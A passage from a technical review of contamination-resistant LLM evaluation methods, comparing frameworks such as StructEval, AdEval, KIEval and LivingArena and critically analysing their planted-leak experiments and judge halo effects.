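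*StructEval* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model write new questions but ties the answers to outside sources. In the paper's example, the seed question is "Which one is not a variety of apple?" The model extracts the test objective, "apple cultivars", and the program retrieves Wikipedia passages about it. The model then uses these passages to write questions at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education whose levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

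A second branch of *StructEval* builds questions about the concepts needed to answer the seed question. It looks up each concept in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object. The subject and relation form the question, and the object is the answer. For example, a triplet giving Australia as the Granny Smith apple's country of origin would become a question about where the apple comes from. The wrong options come from the same narrow category as the right one, in this case other countries.

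The questions written at Bloom's levels then go through several filters. A model discards questions that make no sense without the source passage. Another step tries to answer each question from the retrieved text and drops the question if the answer is wrong. Finally, a varied group of language models answers the remaining questions, and any that all of them get right are discarded as too easy. This last filter makes the new test harder, so a candidate's score on it isn't directly comparable with its score on the original.

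The method expanded the 13,100 questions that Cao and colleagues used from MMLU to 168,900, about 136,000 of them at Bloom's levels and 33,000 about linked concepts. They left out subjects such as logical reasoning and numerical computation, for which the method is unsuitable. A model that has memorized one fact about apples is unlikely to answer a dozen related questions correctly. However, almost every language model has been trained on Wikipedia, so many of the new questions, particularly those made from Wikidata, may test whether the model has stored more facts.

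In *AdEval*, Yang (2026) combines Bloom's levels with web search and tries to keep the new test as difficult as the old one. A language model first extracts each seed question's main idea, which keeps the new questions on the subject, and a list of knowledge points, which vary what they cover. For example, one seed asks which of four regular expressions (patterns for searching text) is equivalent to (a* + b)*(c + d). Its knowledge points include joining two patterns, choosing between them, and the star that means "zero or more repetitions". A model with web access then collects descriptions of the selected points as background for the new questions.

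At the level of remembering, *AdEval* asks which symbol stands for zero or more repetitions. At the level of creating, it asks for a pattern that matches zero or more a's, then one or more b's, then a c or a d. The printed key for the second question appears to be wrong. It gives option C, which begins with `a* + b+`, but in the seed question's notation the middle plus sign means a choice between a's and b's, not a sequence. Option A, which begins with `a*b+`, fits the description.

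To control difficulty, Yang gives both tests to a reference model, such as the small Qwen-7B-Chat, and calculates

Δ = accuracy wanted − accuracy on the new test

where the accuracy wanted is the one on the original test. If Δ is above 5 percentage points, the new test is too hard, and a language model simplifies the questions that the reference model got wrong. If Δ is below −5, the test is too easy, and the model rewrites the correctly answered questions to be more complex. With 60% on the original and 72% on the new test, for example, Δ is −12 and the questions have to become harder. This repeats until the gap is under 5 points. (In the published pseudocode, the loop runs while the gap is already small enough, which must be a slip.)

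The procedure relies on the reference model not having seen the original test. If Qwen had seen it and scored 85% instead of 60%, the same loop would make the new questions easier until Qwen got more than 80% of them right. The leak would in effect set the difficulty of the new test, which was supposed to be free of its influence, and the tuning would remove the drop in Qwen's score between the original and new questions.

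In the last step, several language models vote on each question. It passes if more than half approve it. Otherwise *AdEval* rewrites it. A question can fail, for instance, because its options are unreasonable, its answer is wrong or it is too similar to the seed. The rewriting comes after the tuning, and the algorithm doesn't measure the difficulty again, so rewriting many questions could push the test out of its 5-point range.

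### Examining without a benchmark question

*MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses no seed questions. An interviewer model generates tasks during the examination, and each type of task has a difficulty setting, such as the length of a text string or the complexity of a program. A third model, the supervisor, checks for repeated or unsuitable questions. In the experiments, the candidate got ten questions at each difficulty level, starting with the lowest, until it answered none of the ten correctly.

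The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against difficulty. The formula uses an integral, but the published scores appear to be simple sums of the accuracy at each level. By that method, a candidate that gets 100%, 80%, 40% and 10% right at the first four levels and nothing at the fifth scores 2.3. Among the 23 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 reached level 10 on one arithmetic task and scored 7.2, while GPT-4o reached level 2 and scored 1.7. A scale with no upper limit is useful because strong models now get nearly everything right on many older tests.

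*MACEval* uses no seed question, so there is no leaked item to recall, although a candidate may still know the type of task well from training. But it can't show whether a high MMLU score came from recall, because its tasks have no connection to MMLU. It suits tasks that a program can scale up step by step, and it's hard to see what a program would scale up in a question about why melting ice leaves the water level unchanged.

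*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) starts from a subject instead of a test question. For influenza, the first questions might cover causes, symptoms and types. Before each question, the program looks up a fact to serve as the answer, at first in Wikipedia and at deeper levels in professional and research literature. If the candidate answers correctly, the program picks out concepts from its answer and asks about those. For example, if the candidate mentions influenza viruses, the program may next ask which mutations make them resistant to the drug Tamiflu.

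By default, *DepthCharge* asks 30 questions at each depth, so that the accuracy at deep levels doesn't depend on one or two answers. If ten lines of questioning survive, each gets three questions, and if only one survives, it gets all 30. The questions become more specialized every three depths, moving from common knowledge to textbooks, professional practice, specialist research and recent publications. The examination stops when fewer than 20% of the lines survive. The summary score, Expected Valid Depth, ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 for five commercial models in four subjects, and no model was best in all four subjects.

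Looking up the fact first gives the evaluator a more reliable basis for marking than its own knowledge. But the deeper questions are mainly about rarer facts. Starting from floating ice, *DepthCharge* would be more likely to end up asking about the crystal structure of ice than about a glass of brine, so a model with an excellent memory and little ability to apply what it knows could still answer many of the deeper questions. What the candidate mentions in its answers also affects what it is asked next.

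In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the models examine each other. The questioner sees how its opponent answered earlier questions and looks for a weakness. It then submits a new question with an answer and a procedure for checking it. Three judges from outside the contest must all accept the question before the opponent sees it, and they mark the reply by majority vote. The questioner earns a point if the opponent fails the question and loses one if the judges reject it. For most of the match, the third and later successes in the same subject earn less, which encourages the questioner to search more widely.

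Ten models played 3,600 rounds under these rules. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the valid questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. In some of the rejected questions, the models' calculations contradicted the answer they submitted. In others, the output of code depended on a software version that the question didn't specify. These results cast some doubt on the filter in *KIEval*, which tests only how well the examiner answers questions.

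Most of the weaknesses that the questioners found extended beyond a single question. If an answerer had failed in a subject before, it failed 31.4% of new questions there from the same questioner, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it had shown no weakness. With a different questioner, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%. Even so, failures were hard to find in strong answerers. GPT-5.5 answered 98.6% of the valid questions correctly, and no questioner exposed a failure in more than 23.1% of its rounds. An examiner that writes general follow-ups, as GPT-4 did in 2023, would probably find even fewer gaps in a leading model of late 2026.

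### The frameworks compared

"Conversation" in the table includes examinations in which the replies affect only the difficulty of the next question.

| Framework | Conversation or prepared test | Source of new knowledge | Control of difficulty | Who marks | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *KIEval* | Conversation | The examiner's own knowledge | None fixed; the interactor decides | The evaluator, without an answer key for most questions | Accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence, conciseness, overall |
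| *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* | Conversation, with the first question rewritten in advance | The reference solution and the examiner's own knowledge | Rewriting aims to keep it the same; hints make retries easier | The examiner, with the reference solution | Score at each attempt, follow-up accuracy, types of error or qualities of the answer |
| *JudgeAgent* | Conversation | The benchmark's reference texts, through a graph | Three levels, set by the running average | The examiner, with an answer key | Accuracy, score weighted by difficulty, written report on knowledge and reasoning |
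| Meta Probing Agents | Prepared test | The rewriting model, for background and the extra option | Choice and combination of principles | Answer key | Language understanding, problem solving, domain knowledge |
| *StructEval* | Prepared test | Wikipedia and Wikidata | Removal of questions that every model in a group gets right | Answer key | Accuracy at six Bloom levels and on linked concepts |
| *AdEval* | Prepared test | Web search | Within 5 points of the original test on a reference model | Answer key | Accuracy at six Bloom levels |
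| *MACEval* | Conversation | Tasks generated during the examination | Rises until the candidate gets nothing right | The interviewer | Area under the curve and highest level, for each task |
| *DepthCharge* | Conversation | Wikipedia, then professional and research literature | More specialized every three depths | An evaluator model, with the fact it looked up | Expected Valid Depth, for each subject |
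| *LivingArena* | Conversation | The questioner's own knowledge | Left to the questioner, with rewards for exposing failures | Majority of three outside judges | Accuracy as answerer, success as questioner, joint rating |

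## Do examiners see through leaks planted on purpose?

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a public model trained on, so they can't tell from its scores whether an examiner copes with leaks. In a planted-leak experiment, researchers control this by training one copy of a model on the test and another without it. They then give both copies the original questions and the examiner's questions. The leaked copy should score much higher on the original questions. If it has learned only the answers, it should do no better than the clean copy on the examiner's questions.

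Four teams planted leaks to test their own frameworks, all in models of at most 30 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. The leaks usually raised scores on the original questions by tens of points. With the examiner, the same models gained far less, and in one framework they lost points. So a leak doesn't inflate examiner scores by much. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether those scores measure understanding, because a model can do badly with an examiner for reasons other than a lack of understanding.

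### A leaked science test

Yu and colleagues planted their leak in Meta's base model LLaMA-2 7B. They fine-tuned three copies on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The control copy, "Normal", had no further training. The second copy's fine-tuning data also included the ARC-Challenge test with its answers. The third was trained on the test during additional pre-training, before the fine-tuning. The table also includes LLaMA-2 7B Chat, Meta's chat version of the model.

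| Model | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | *KIEval* score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Leak in pre-training | 76.8% | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 57.8% | 77.9 |

The leaks raised accuracy by 17 and 24 points and lowered the conversation score by 10 and 15 points. Yu and colleagues call the leaked models "slightly worse" than the control, which understates the drop. The leaked models also had shorter conversations because they tended to leave the topic or stick to the same wrong claim. The researchers infer that training on a test adds only memorized answers, not knowledge that a model can use elsewhere.

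But memorizing answers doesn't explain why the leaked models scored worse. A model that has memorized the answers to about 1,170 science questions should still know the science it knew before and score about the same as Normal.

### Did the extra training damage the models?

The most likely cause is that the additional training damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. Differences in chat training can change the score about as much as the leaks seemed to. LLaMA-2 7B Chat's accuracy is only 5 points above Normal's, but its conversation score is almost 12 points higher. Both models come from the same base, so most of the difference probably comes from Meta's more thorough chat training.

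Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they ran it to show that LLM-as-a-judge is also vulnerable to leaks. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations with fixed questions, in which a language model marks the replies out of 10. They trained Normal further to imitate GPT-4's answers to those 80 items. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75, so the judge did reward memorized answers.

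Accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, from 52.35% to 52.25%, as expected when no ARC question has leaked. But the *KIEval* score dropped from 62.60 to 57.46, and recall of ARC answers can't be the reason. A small amount of training on unrelated material lowered the score by 5 points, half the drop seen after the ARC leak in fine-tuning.

That 5-point drop needs some caution, because scores for models with the same name differ between the published comparisons. Normal scores 66.3 in one and 62.60 in the other, and LLaMA-2 7B Chat scores 77.9 in one and 74.4 elsewhere. Yu and colleagues don't explain the differences. If these are the same models, their scores can shift by 3 or 4 points with no change in training. The drops of 10 and 15 points after the ARC leaks are much larger.

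The leaked models also show a sign of damage outside the conversations. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Yu and colleagues measured it on questions from ARC's training set, which resemble the test questions but were not part of the planted leak. The loss was 3.12 for Normal, 4.05 after the leak in fine-tuning and 3.88 after the leak in pre-training. On the usual logarithmic scale, the leaked models gave the actual next piece of text, on average, less than half the probability that Normal gave it. Stored answers alone shouldn't make a model worse at predicting ordinary school science questions.

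The model with the pre-training leak also lost twice as many points for conciseness as for accuracy, so its lower score seems to reflect wordier answers more than a loss of scientific knowledge.

This does not suggest that the leaked models understood the subject. A model that gained 24 points of accuracy by learning real science should have shown at least some of it in conversation. But the damage could have hidden a modest gain in understanding, and the size of that gain can't be known without measuring the damage separately. The drop from 66.3 to 51.2 therefore does not measure how little the model understood.

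### Yi-6B, a suspected leak in a public model

Yu and colleagues also suspect a natural leak in Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Across five benchmarks it had the highest average accuracy of the seven models they tested, 75.4%, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 72.1%. The gap was widest on C-Eval, the Chinese exam questions:

| Model | Accuracy on C-Eval | *KIEval* score on C-Eval | MT-Bench score |
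| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B | 71.5% | 55.6 | 4.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.8% | 83.3 | 8.39 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 42.0% | 61.0 | 6.86 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 37.8% | 54.4 | 6.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 52.2 | 6.84 |

In conversation, Yi-6B was about as good as other models of its size. The correlation between accuracy and conversation score on C-Eval is 0.43 with Yi-6B included and 0.92 without it (1 would mean that accuracy and score rise together in a perfect straight line).

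This looks suspicious, but it has innocent explanations too. Yi-6B trained on a lot of Chinese text, while the LLaMA models trained mostly on English, so it should do better on a Chinese exam. That doesn't explain its strong English results, such as 79.0% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 80.4% of the much larger LLaMA-2 70B. Its weak conversations may just reflect poor conversational ability, since it also scored lowest of all seven models on MT-Bench, which is unrelated to C-Eval and ARC. A model that is poor at conversation will get a lower *KIEval* score than its knowledge warrants, whether or not the benchmark has leaked.

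The improved correlation adds little evidence of a leak, because leaving out the worst-fitting of seven points nearly always improves a correlation. Citing Yi-6B as proof that the examiner detects leaks would also be circular, because Yu and colleagues suspect a leak on the grounds that the two scores disagree. Such a gap is a good reason to look into a model's training data, and they present it only as a concern.

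### Mathematics problems with the numbers taken out

Kim and colleagues tested a different defence. Their experiment covers only the step in which the examiner rewrites the seed question. The models exposed to the leak got no hints or follow-up questions, so the experiment did not test the interview itself.

They fine-tuned OLMoE and Zephyr-7B, two open models whose makers have disclosed the training data, on seven data mixtures each. Four of the mixtures included the MATH test problems. Each model was trained for ten passes over the data, which is more than enough for memorization. The table gives the share of correct answers.

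| Fine-tuning data | OLMoE, original problems | OLMoE, rewritten | Zephyr, original problems | Zephyr, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH training problems | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| MATH training problems and GSM8K | 7% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| GSM8K | 7% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| **MATH test problems** | 84% | 8% | 61% | 10% |
| **MATH test** and training problems | 77% | 15% | 64% | 17% |
| **MATH test problems** and general instructions | 56% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
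| **MATH test problems** and GSM8K | 75% | 10% | 42% | 8% |

The clean OLMoE models averaged 8% on the original problems and 5% on the rewritten ones. For the leaked models, the published averages are 69% and 12%. The clean Zephyr models averaged 8% and 2%, compared with 42% and 11% for the leaked ones. (The leaked averages on the original problems seem to leave out the models trained on the test alone. With all four rows they are 73% for OLMoE and 47% for Zephyr.)

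Rewriting the problems clearly removed most of the inflation. On the rewritten problems, the leaked models scored only 6 to 9 points higher than the clean ones, and Kim and colleagues call their performance comparable. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the leaked OLMoE models still solved more than twice as many rewritten problems as the clean ones, and the leaked Zephyr models about five times as many.

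The fairest comparison is between models trained only on MATH's training problems and those trained only on its test problems, since both practised the same kind of mathematics in the same way. On the rewritten problems, OLMoE scored 5% after training on the training problems and 8% after training on the test problems, while Zephyr scored 1% and 10%. Rewriting the problems therefore did not remove all of the leak's advantage.

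This is unsurprising because the method stays the same. A model that has memorized the solution to the cake problem (divide the flour by two pounds, multiply by ten) can replace 1.5 with y and get 5y. Whether that is still recall is debatable. Applying a stored method to a changed problem is a small part of what the frameworks mean by understanding, so these models may have learned a little mathematics from the leak along with the answers.

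Rewriting also changes the task from finding a number to finding a formula, and one published interview shows what this can do. The original problem says that

√(104√6 + 468√10 + 144√15 + 2006) = a√2 + b√3 + c√5

for some positive whole numbers a, b and c, and asks for their product. The answer is 13 × 4 × 18 = 936. In the new version, the four numbers under the root are x, y, z and w. Squaring the right-hand side shows that x = 2ab, y = 2ac and z = 2bc, so the product abc is now √(xyz/8).

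Llama 3.1 70B found those three equations, but instead of giving a formula, it chose the smallest values that seemed to fit and set a, b and c to 1. It had done most of the relevant mathematics and still got the answer wrong, probably because the question is worded as if the answer were a number. A failure like this doesn't prove that a correct answer to the original question would have come from memory.

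The clean models had trouble with the new format too. Zephyr's average fell from 8% to 2%, although the test had not been leaked to it. Scores this close to zero can hardly distinguish a model with a little mathematical ability from one with none. Planting a leak in a model that can solve half of the problems without it would be far more informative, because it would test whether real ability still raises scores after the rewriting.

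On DepthQA, Kim and colleagues had the opposite difficulty, since one of the models already did well without a leak. The score here is the share of facts in an answer that are correct. They split the questions into two halves of about 850 and trained one copy of each model on each half:

| Model and training data | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE, other half | 70% | 71% |
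| OLMoE, tested half | 100% | 80% |
| Zephyr, other half | 84% | 80% |
| Zephyr, tested half | 86% | 85% |

For OLMoE, rewriting the questions cut the advantage from the leak from 30 points to 9. For Zephyr, the leak had hardly raised the score on the original questions, and the advantage was larger on the rewritten ones. The leaked half included the reference solutions, which also answer the rewritten questions.

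### New questions on the same subject

Cao and colleagues ran the best-controlled of the four experiments. They trained both copies of each model on the same general instructions. The leaked copy also trained on the test questions, while the clean copy trained on an equal number of multiple-choice questions from an unrelated benchmark called Xiezhi. The two copies therefore had the same amount of training in the same format, a control that the *KIEval* experiment lacked.

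They did this with five models of 7 to 30 billion parameters and four benchmarks, and compared *StructEval* with simpler ways of changing a test. These are the results for MMLU:

| Version of MMLU | LLaMA-2 13B, clean | LLaMA-2 13B, leaked | Gain from the leak, all five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 59.3% | 91.0% | 29 to 40 points |
| Questions reworded by ChatGPT | 58.2% | 86.1% | 23 to 37 points |
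| Answer options shuffled | 58.9% | 78.0% | 16 to 29 points |
| *StructEval* | 56.5% | 57.3% | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

Rewording the questions barely helped, because the models trained on leaked questions had evidently stored more than the exact wording and easily recognized paraphrases. Shuffling the answer options helped somewhat more, presumably because it defeats a model that has stored only the letter of the correct answer. Neither is much of a defence on its own, which is a problem for any framework that relies on surface changes.

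On the related questions in *StructEval*, by contrast, the leak changed scores by at most 2 points in either direction across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This fits the suspicion that the *KIEval* models lost points because of their training rather than the leak itself. It doesn't prove it, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal damage to a model's ability to hold a conversation.

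A test can also resist a leak by testing something different from the original. If a history exam replaced a leaked chemistry exam, students with the answer key would gain nothing, but the new exam would be a poor measure of their chemistry. Human reviewers checked samples of the *StructEval* questions and found that at least 95% matched the original test objective or a related concept, so the questions don't stray that far.

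However, the scores suggest that the new questions have drifted somewhat from the originals. The clean models scored 13 to 23 points higher on the original ARC-Easy than on the original ARC-Challenge, but each model's scores on the new versions differed by at most 1.4 points. The new versions have lost the difference in difficulty between the two tests, and they may no longer test some of what the original questions did.

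Yang planted leaks in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 300 questions each from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Each pair of figures gives the clean model's accuracy and then the leaked model's:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, *AdEval* | ARC-Challenge, original | ARC-Challenge, *AdEval* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.9% → 85.2% | 60.4% → 64.6% | 83.0% → 99.0% | 81.4% → 81.1% |
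| Llama 3 8B | 55.5% → 84.4% | 60.8% → 63.0% | 73.1% → 96.3% | 74.6% → 73.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.7% → 90.3% | 66.5% → 62.9% | 83.8% → 94.6% | 82.7% → 82.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, the leak made practically no difference to scores on the new test. On MMLU, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 4.2, far smaller than the gains of 24 to 29 points on the original. The clean models seem to have received no substitute training, unlike those in the *StructEval* experiment, so each difference combines the effect of the leak with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

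That second effect may not be small. When Yang tried Auto-Dataset, another method of generating new questions, the leaked Qwen2 scored 8.1 points below the clean one. There is no obvious way for a leak to cause such a loss. If fine-tuning can lower the score on one new test by 8 points, a change close to zero on another could be a gain from the leak cancelled by a loss from the training.

Yang couldn't plant a leak in the training data of six models that are available only through their companies' interfaces, so the study simulated one by adding the original question to the prompt. The models answered the new questions with and without this addition. Four models' scores changed by about a point or less. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 2.9 points and GLM-4 Flash 5.3, though GLM-4 Flash also refused to answer about 5% of the questions. With LatestEval, a method that builds questions from recent texts,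 the same addition raised scores by roughly 4 to 8 points. The test is useful for checking whether the old question helps a model answer the new one, but it's a rather poor imitation of a leak, because seeing a question in the prompt is quite different from having trained on it with its answer.

### What would a better experiment look like?

The easiest improvement is to leak half of a benchmark and examine the model on seed questions from both halves, so that the model serves as its own control. If training has damaged the model's ability to converse, scores on both halves will fall equally, and any difference between them must come from the leak. Yu and colleagues could have run a partial version of this test on their existing models by using seed questions from MMLU to examine the ones trained on ARC-Challenge. A similar drop on MMLU would have suggested general damage, and a drop on ARC-Challenge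 alone an effect of the leak.

The biggest gap in all four experiments is that none includes a model that has actually learned the subject. Each compares a model that has memorized a test with one that hasn't. The examiner succeeds if it gives both about the same score, so an examiner that gave every model 50 points out of 100 would pass.

To show that the score depends on understanding, researchers could train one copy of a model on the benchmark's questions and answers, and another on textbook chapters about the same topics, until both reach the same accuracy on the original test. In the ice example, one copy would be trained on the question about the glass of fresh water with its answer, B, and the other on a chapter about buoyancy, and both would then answer B. If the examiner measures understanding, the copy trained on the chapter should do clearly better on the questions about brine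 and the pebble. Both copies would need the same chat training, or the comparison would have the same problem as the LLaMA-2 7B comparison.

The form of the leak matters too. In the planted leaks, models were trained on the complete test, including correct answers, two to ten times. Leaks in real training data are often partial or reworded. The effect of Spiesberger's reworded duplicates may be harder for an examiner to expose than a memorized list of answer letters, because a model trained on them can answer at least some new questions of the same type.

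A leak could also include good explanations. The MT-Bench experiment showed that a judge rewards memorized GPT-4 answers, but the model that had memorized them was never asked follow-up questions about those items. Someone could train a model on ARC questions with GPT-4's explanations, and perhaps with saved interviews about them, then count how many rounds it takes before the interactor asks something the memorized material doesn't cover. That would be a much harder test for *KIEval* than a leak of bare answers.

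Finally, the experiments need repeating on larger and newer models. Larger models are probably better at adapting a stored solution, so replacing 1.5 cups of flour with y cups would hinder them less than it did OLMoE and Zephyr. They would also need harder benchmarks, because if the clean copy already gets 95% of a test right, a leak can add at most 5 points, which leaves very little inflation for the examiner to detect.

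## Do the separate scores measure understanding?

The planted-leak experiments suggest that an examiner gives few marks for memorized answers, but they are not evidence that the candidates earning marks understand the material. Most frameworks report several scores instead of one, which ought to help because a candidate that only recalls answers should do well on some scores and badly on others.

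The frameworks split their scores in three different ways. *KIEval* marks qualities of a reply. Zhu and colleagues score abilities, each by its own changes to the test questions. Yang sorts questions by Bloom's levels of thinking, as *StructEval* does. A candidate that has memorized a leaked test should fare roughly like this:

| Scores | What it should lose | What it could keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
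| Qualities: accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence, conciseness | Accuracy and logic, once the questions leave the stored text | Relevance, coherence and conciseness |
| Abilities: language understanding, problem solving, domain knowledge | Some language understanding, if it stored only the letter of each answer | Nearly everything, if it stored the wording of each answer |
| Levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating, creating | The higher levels, if the questions really require them | Remembering, and any question close to a text it knows |

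The ability scores look the weakest here. Zhu and colleagues test domain knowledge by adding an extra wrong option, so a candidate that has stored the sentence "the level stays the same" keeps its full score there without any knowledge of physics. A candidate that has stored only the letter B will lose marks for language understanding, because that score includes the shuffled options. It would then appear to read poorly but know the subject well, which is close to the opposite of the truth.

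### What did the leaked models lose?

In the invented conversations about ice, the candidate that relied on recall lost marks almost entirely on accuracy and logic. The LLaMA-2 7B models that Yu and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge show a different pattern. The percentages in brackets are the loss relative to Normal, the copy trained without the leak.

| Dimension | Normal | Leak in fine-tuning | Leak in pre-training |
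| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 52.8 (−14%) | 50.8 (−18%) |
| Logic | 62.1 | 52.3 (−16%) | 49.9 (−20%) |
| Relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 (−14%) | 65.6 (−22%) |
| Coherence | 69.2 | 60.2 (−13%) | 54.5 (−21%) |
| Conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 (−18%) | 49.0 (−31%) |

All five scores fell by about the same proportion after the leak in fine-tuning, while accuracy fell the least after the leak in pre-training. Neither model trained on the leaked benchmark gave the answers that would be expected if recall had replaced understanding, which are on topic and brief but factually wrong.

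The most likely reason is the damage to conversational ability seen in the overall scores. The scoring rule may also contribute. If the program counts rounds lost to early stopping as zero, every shortened conversation loses about the same share of every score. Either way, nobody could have detected recall from these profiles. The separate scores were still useful because they showed a large drop in conciseness, which the overall score would have hidden. That drop is one of the clues that the extra training had harmed the models.

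### Accuracy and logic, or correctness twice?

Accuracy and logic scores differ by less than a point for all three models in the table and for Meta's own chat model, which scored 75.3 and 75.9. Across the seven public models and five benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 39.5 to 97.1, but logic is within 3.3 points of it in all 35 combinations. The largest gaps are on HellaSwag, where the questions need common sense more than facts.

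Some of this agreement must be real. A candidate that gets its facts wrong will often reach unsound conclusions, and averages over 200 conversations can hide differences between single replies. But the agreement could also come from the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of the work influences every mark. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's argument may mark its spelling generously. Psychologists described the effect in human raters more than a century ago.

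*KIEval*'s marking format can easily produce a halo effect, where one mark influences the others. GPT-4 gives all its marks in one reply, so it has already written its comment and mark for accuracy before it marks logic. *KIEval* instructs it to mark each dimension independently, but this may not be enough to prevent the effect.

The halo effect can't be total, though, because on ARC-Easy LLaMA-2 70B scored higher than MPT-7B for accuracy (90.3 against 63.9) but lower for conciseness (79.6 against 81.8). GPT-4's scores separate style from substance fairly well, and the main doubt is whether they separate two kinds of substance.

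### How independently do language models mark?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in 12 language models that marked student essays. A good writer can be good at several things, so raw marks for different criteria can correlate without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each mark from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then subtracted the prediction from the actual mark to get a residual. If a judge's residuals for different criteria rise and fall together, something other than the overall quality of the essay is probably affecting the marks.

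On Portuguese essays with five criteria, the residuals had an average correlation of 0.26, and single judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human markers did no better in a comparison on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the median judge had a correlation of 0.19, and the two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37, and the two human markers had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with people as unresolved, because an earlier version that used different essays for judges and people had given the opposite result.

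When Sunkavalli asked for each mark in a separate call, the median correlation across six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The essays hadn't changed, so about half of the overlap seems to have come from giving the marks together. The other half may be a halo that survives separate calls, or a real connection between the criteria that the statistical model missed.

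*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge's score on one criterion changes with the other criteria on the list, even if the response stays the same. Adding conciseness to the list could therefore change a candidate's accuracy score, so accuracy scores from frameworks with different lists aren't quite comparable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion for its main results to avoid halo effects.

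Essays are not interviews, and nobody seems to have repeated these tests on *KIEval*'s conversations. It would be easy enough to mark saved conversations again with five separate calls. A sharper test would use replies written so that accuracy and logic come apart. Take these two answers to the question about the ice cube in fresh water:

- "Floating ice pushes aside its full volume of water. This cube takes up about 33 millilitres and melts into 30, so the level falls."
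- "The level stays the same, because ice and water are the same substance."

The first answer reasons correctly from a false premise, so it deserves a low mark for accuracy and a high one for logic. The second contains only true statements, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its reason, since the level would change if the same ice had been held under the surface before it melted. An evaluator that gives each answer similar marks for accuracy and logic is not scoring logic separately.

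### Three abilities with a correlation of 0.99

Zhu and colleagues avoid the halo problem because a program marks their multiple-choice tests against an answer key. They made three versions of each test, one per ability, and compared the scores of six models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The correlation between language understanding and problem solving was 0.994, and the correlation for each of the other two pairs was 0.986. They conclude that the three abilities are strongly related, with language understanding and problem solving the most closely related.

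All three versions of MMLU are built from the same questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.4% on the original, 75.2% on the language understanding version, 81.5% on the problem solving version and 81.4% on the domain knowledge version. A model that can answer a question about contract law will usually still answer it after somebody rewords it or adds background or a fifth option. This design makes high correlations between the scores almost inevitable, so they are weak evidence of how the abilities relate.

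A fairer comparison uses the published scores to calculate how many points each model loses under each kind of change. On this measure, domain knowledge is almost uncorrelated with the other two abilities, at between about −0.2 and 0.1 on the two benchmarks. Language understanding and problem solving still correlate strongly, at about 0.9 on MMLU and 0.8 on ARC-Challenge. With only six models and differences of a few points, these figures could easily be due to chance, but they do show that the 0.99 correlation gives little support to any claim about abilities.

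The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' finding that the abilities were more strongly correlated in larger models. They call this a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer, and compare the correlations to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. They tested two small models, three medium ones and three large ones.

A deeper problem is that they interpret a lower score in two ways, either as evidence that the model reads poorly, is easily distracted or lacks knowledge, or as evidence that it had memorized the original question. In a small check, they had experts write 30 new reasoning questions, which GPT-4 can't have memorized, and applied their changes. GPT-4 got 60% right both before and after. If the changes really don't lower scores on new questions, then the drop on MMLU reflects memorization and doesn't measure the three abilities.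 Thirty questions are too few to settle that, and harder background or better wrong options might well have lowered GPT-4's score. Still, using the drop as an ability score would first require a larger test of this kind.

### Is choosing an answer "creating"?

Bloom's levels should give the clearest evidence, since they range from remembering a fact to creating something new. A candidate that relies mostly on memory ought to score well on the lowest levels and badly on the highest.

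In Yang's results, difficulty doesn't rise steadily through Bloom's levels. The small Qwen model did worst at "applying" and "creating" on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and better at "understanding" and "evaluating". Evaluating is fifth of Bloom's six levels, so it should have been among the hardest. The leak hardly changed the score at any level. This suggests that the scores resist leaks, but it also means they can't be used to tell whether a model has memorized the answers.

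One reason may be that a language model attached the labels when it wrote the questions, and every question is multiple choice. The "creating" item about regular expressions offers four finished patterns, so the candidate doesn't have to create anything. It can test a string that should match, such as "aabc", against each option and cross out the ones that fail. The item is a reasonable test of whether the candidate can apply the rules of regular expressions. To test creating, the examiner would have to remove the options and let the candidate write its own pattern, which a program could mark by running it on a list of strings.

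Questions like that are harder to mark in most subjects, which is presumably why the prepared tests avoid them, but they fit naturally into a conversation. The interactor can ask the candidate to invent a case in which melting ice makes the water level fall. A candidate that proposes ice with a pebble frozen inside has produced an example that was not on any list. *KIEval* has no separate score for inventing examples, so this one would count under accuracy and logic.

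### What happens in an average

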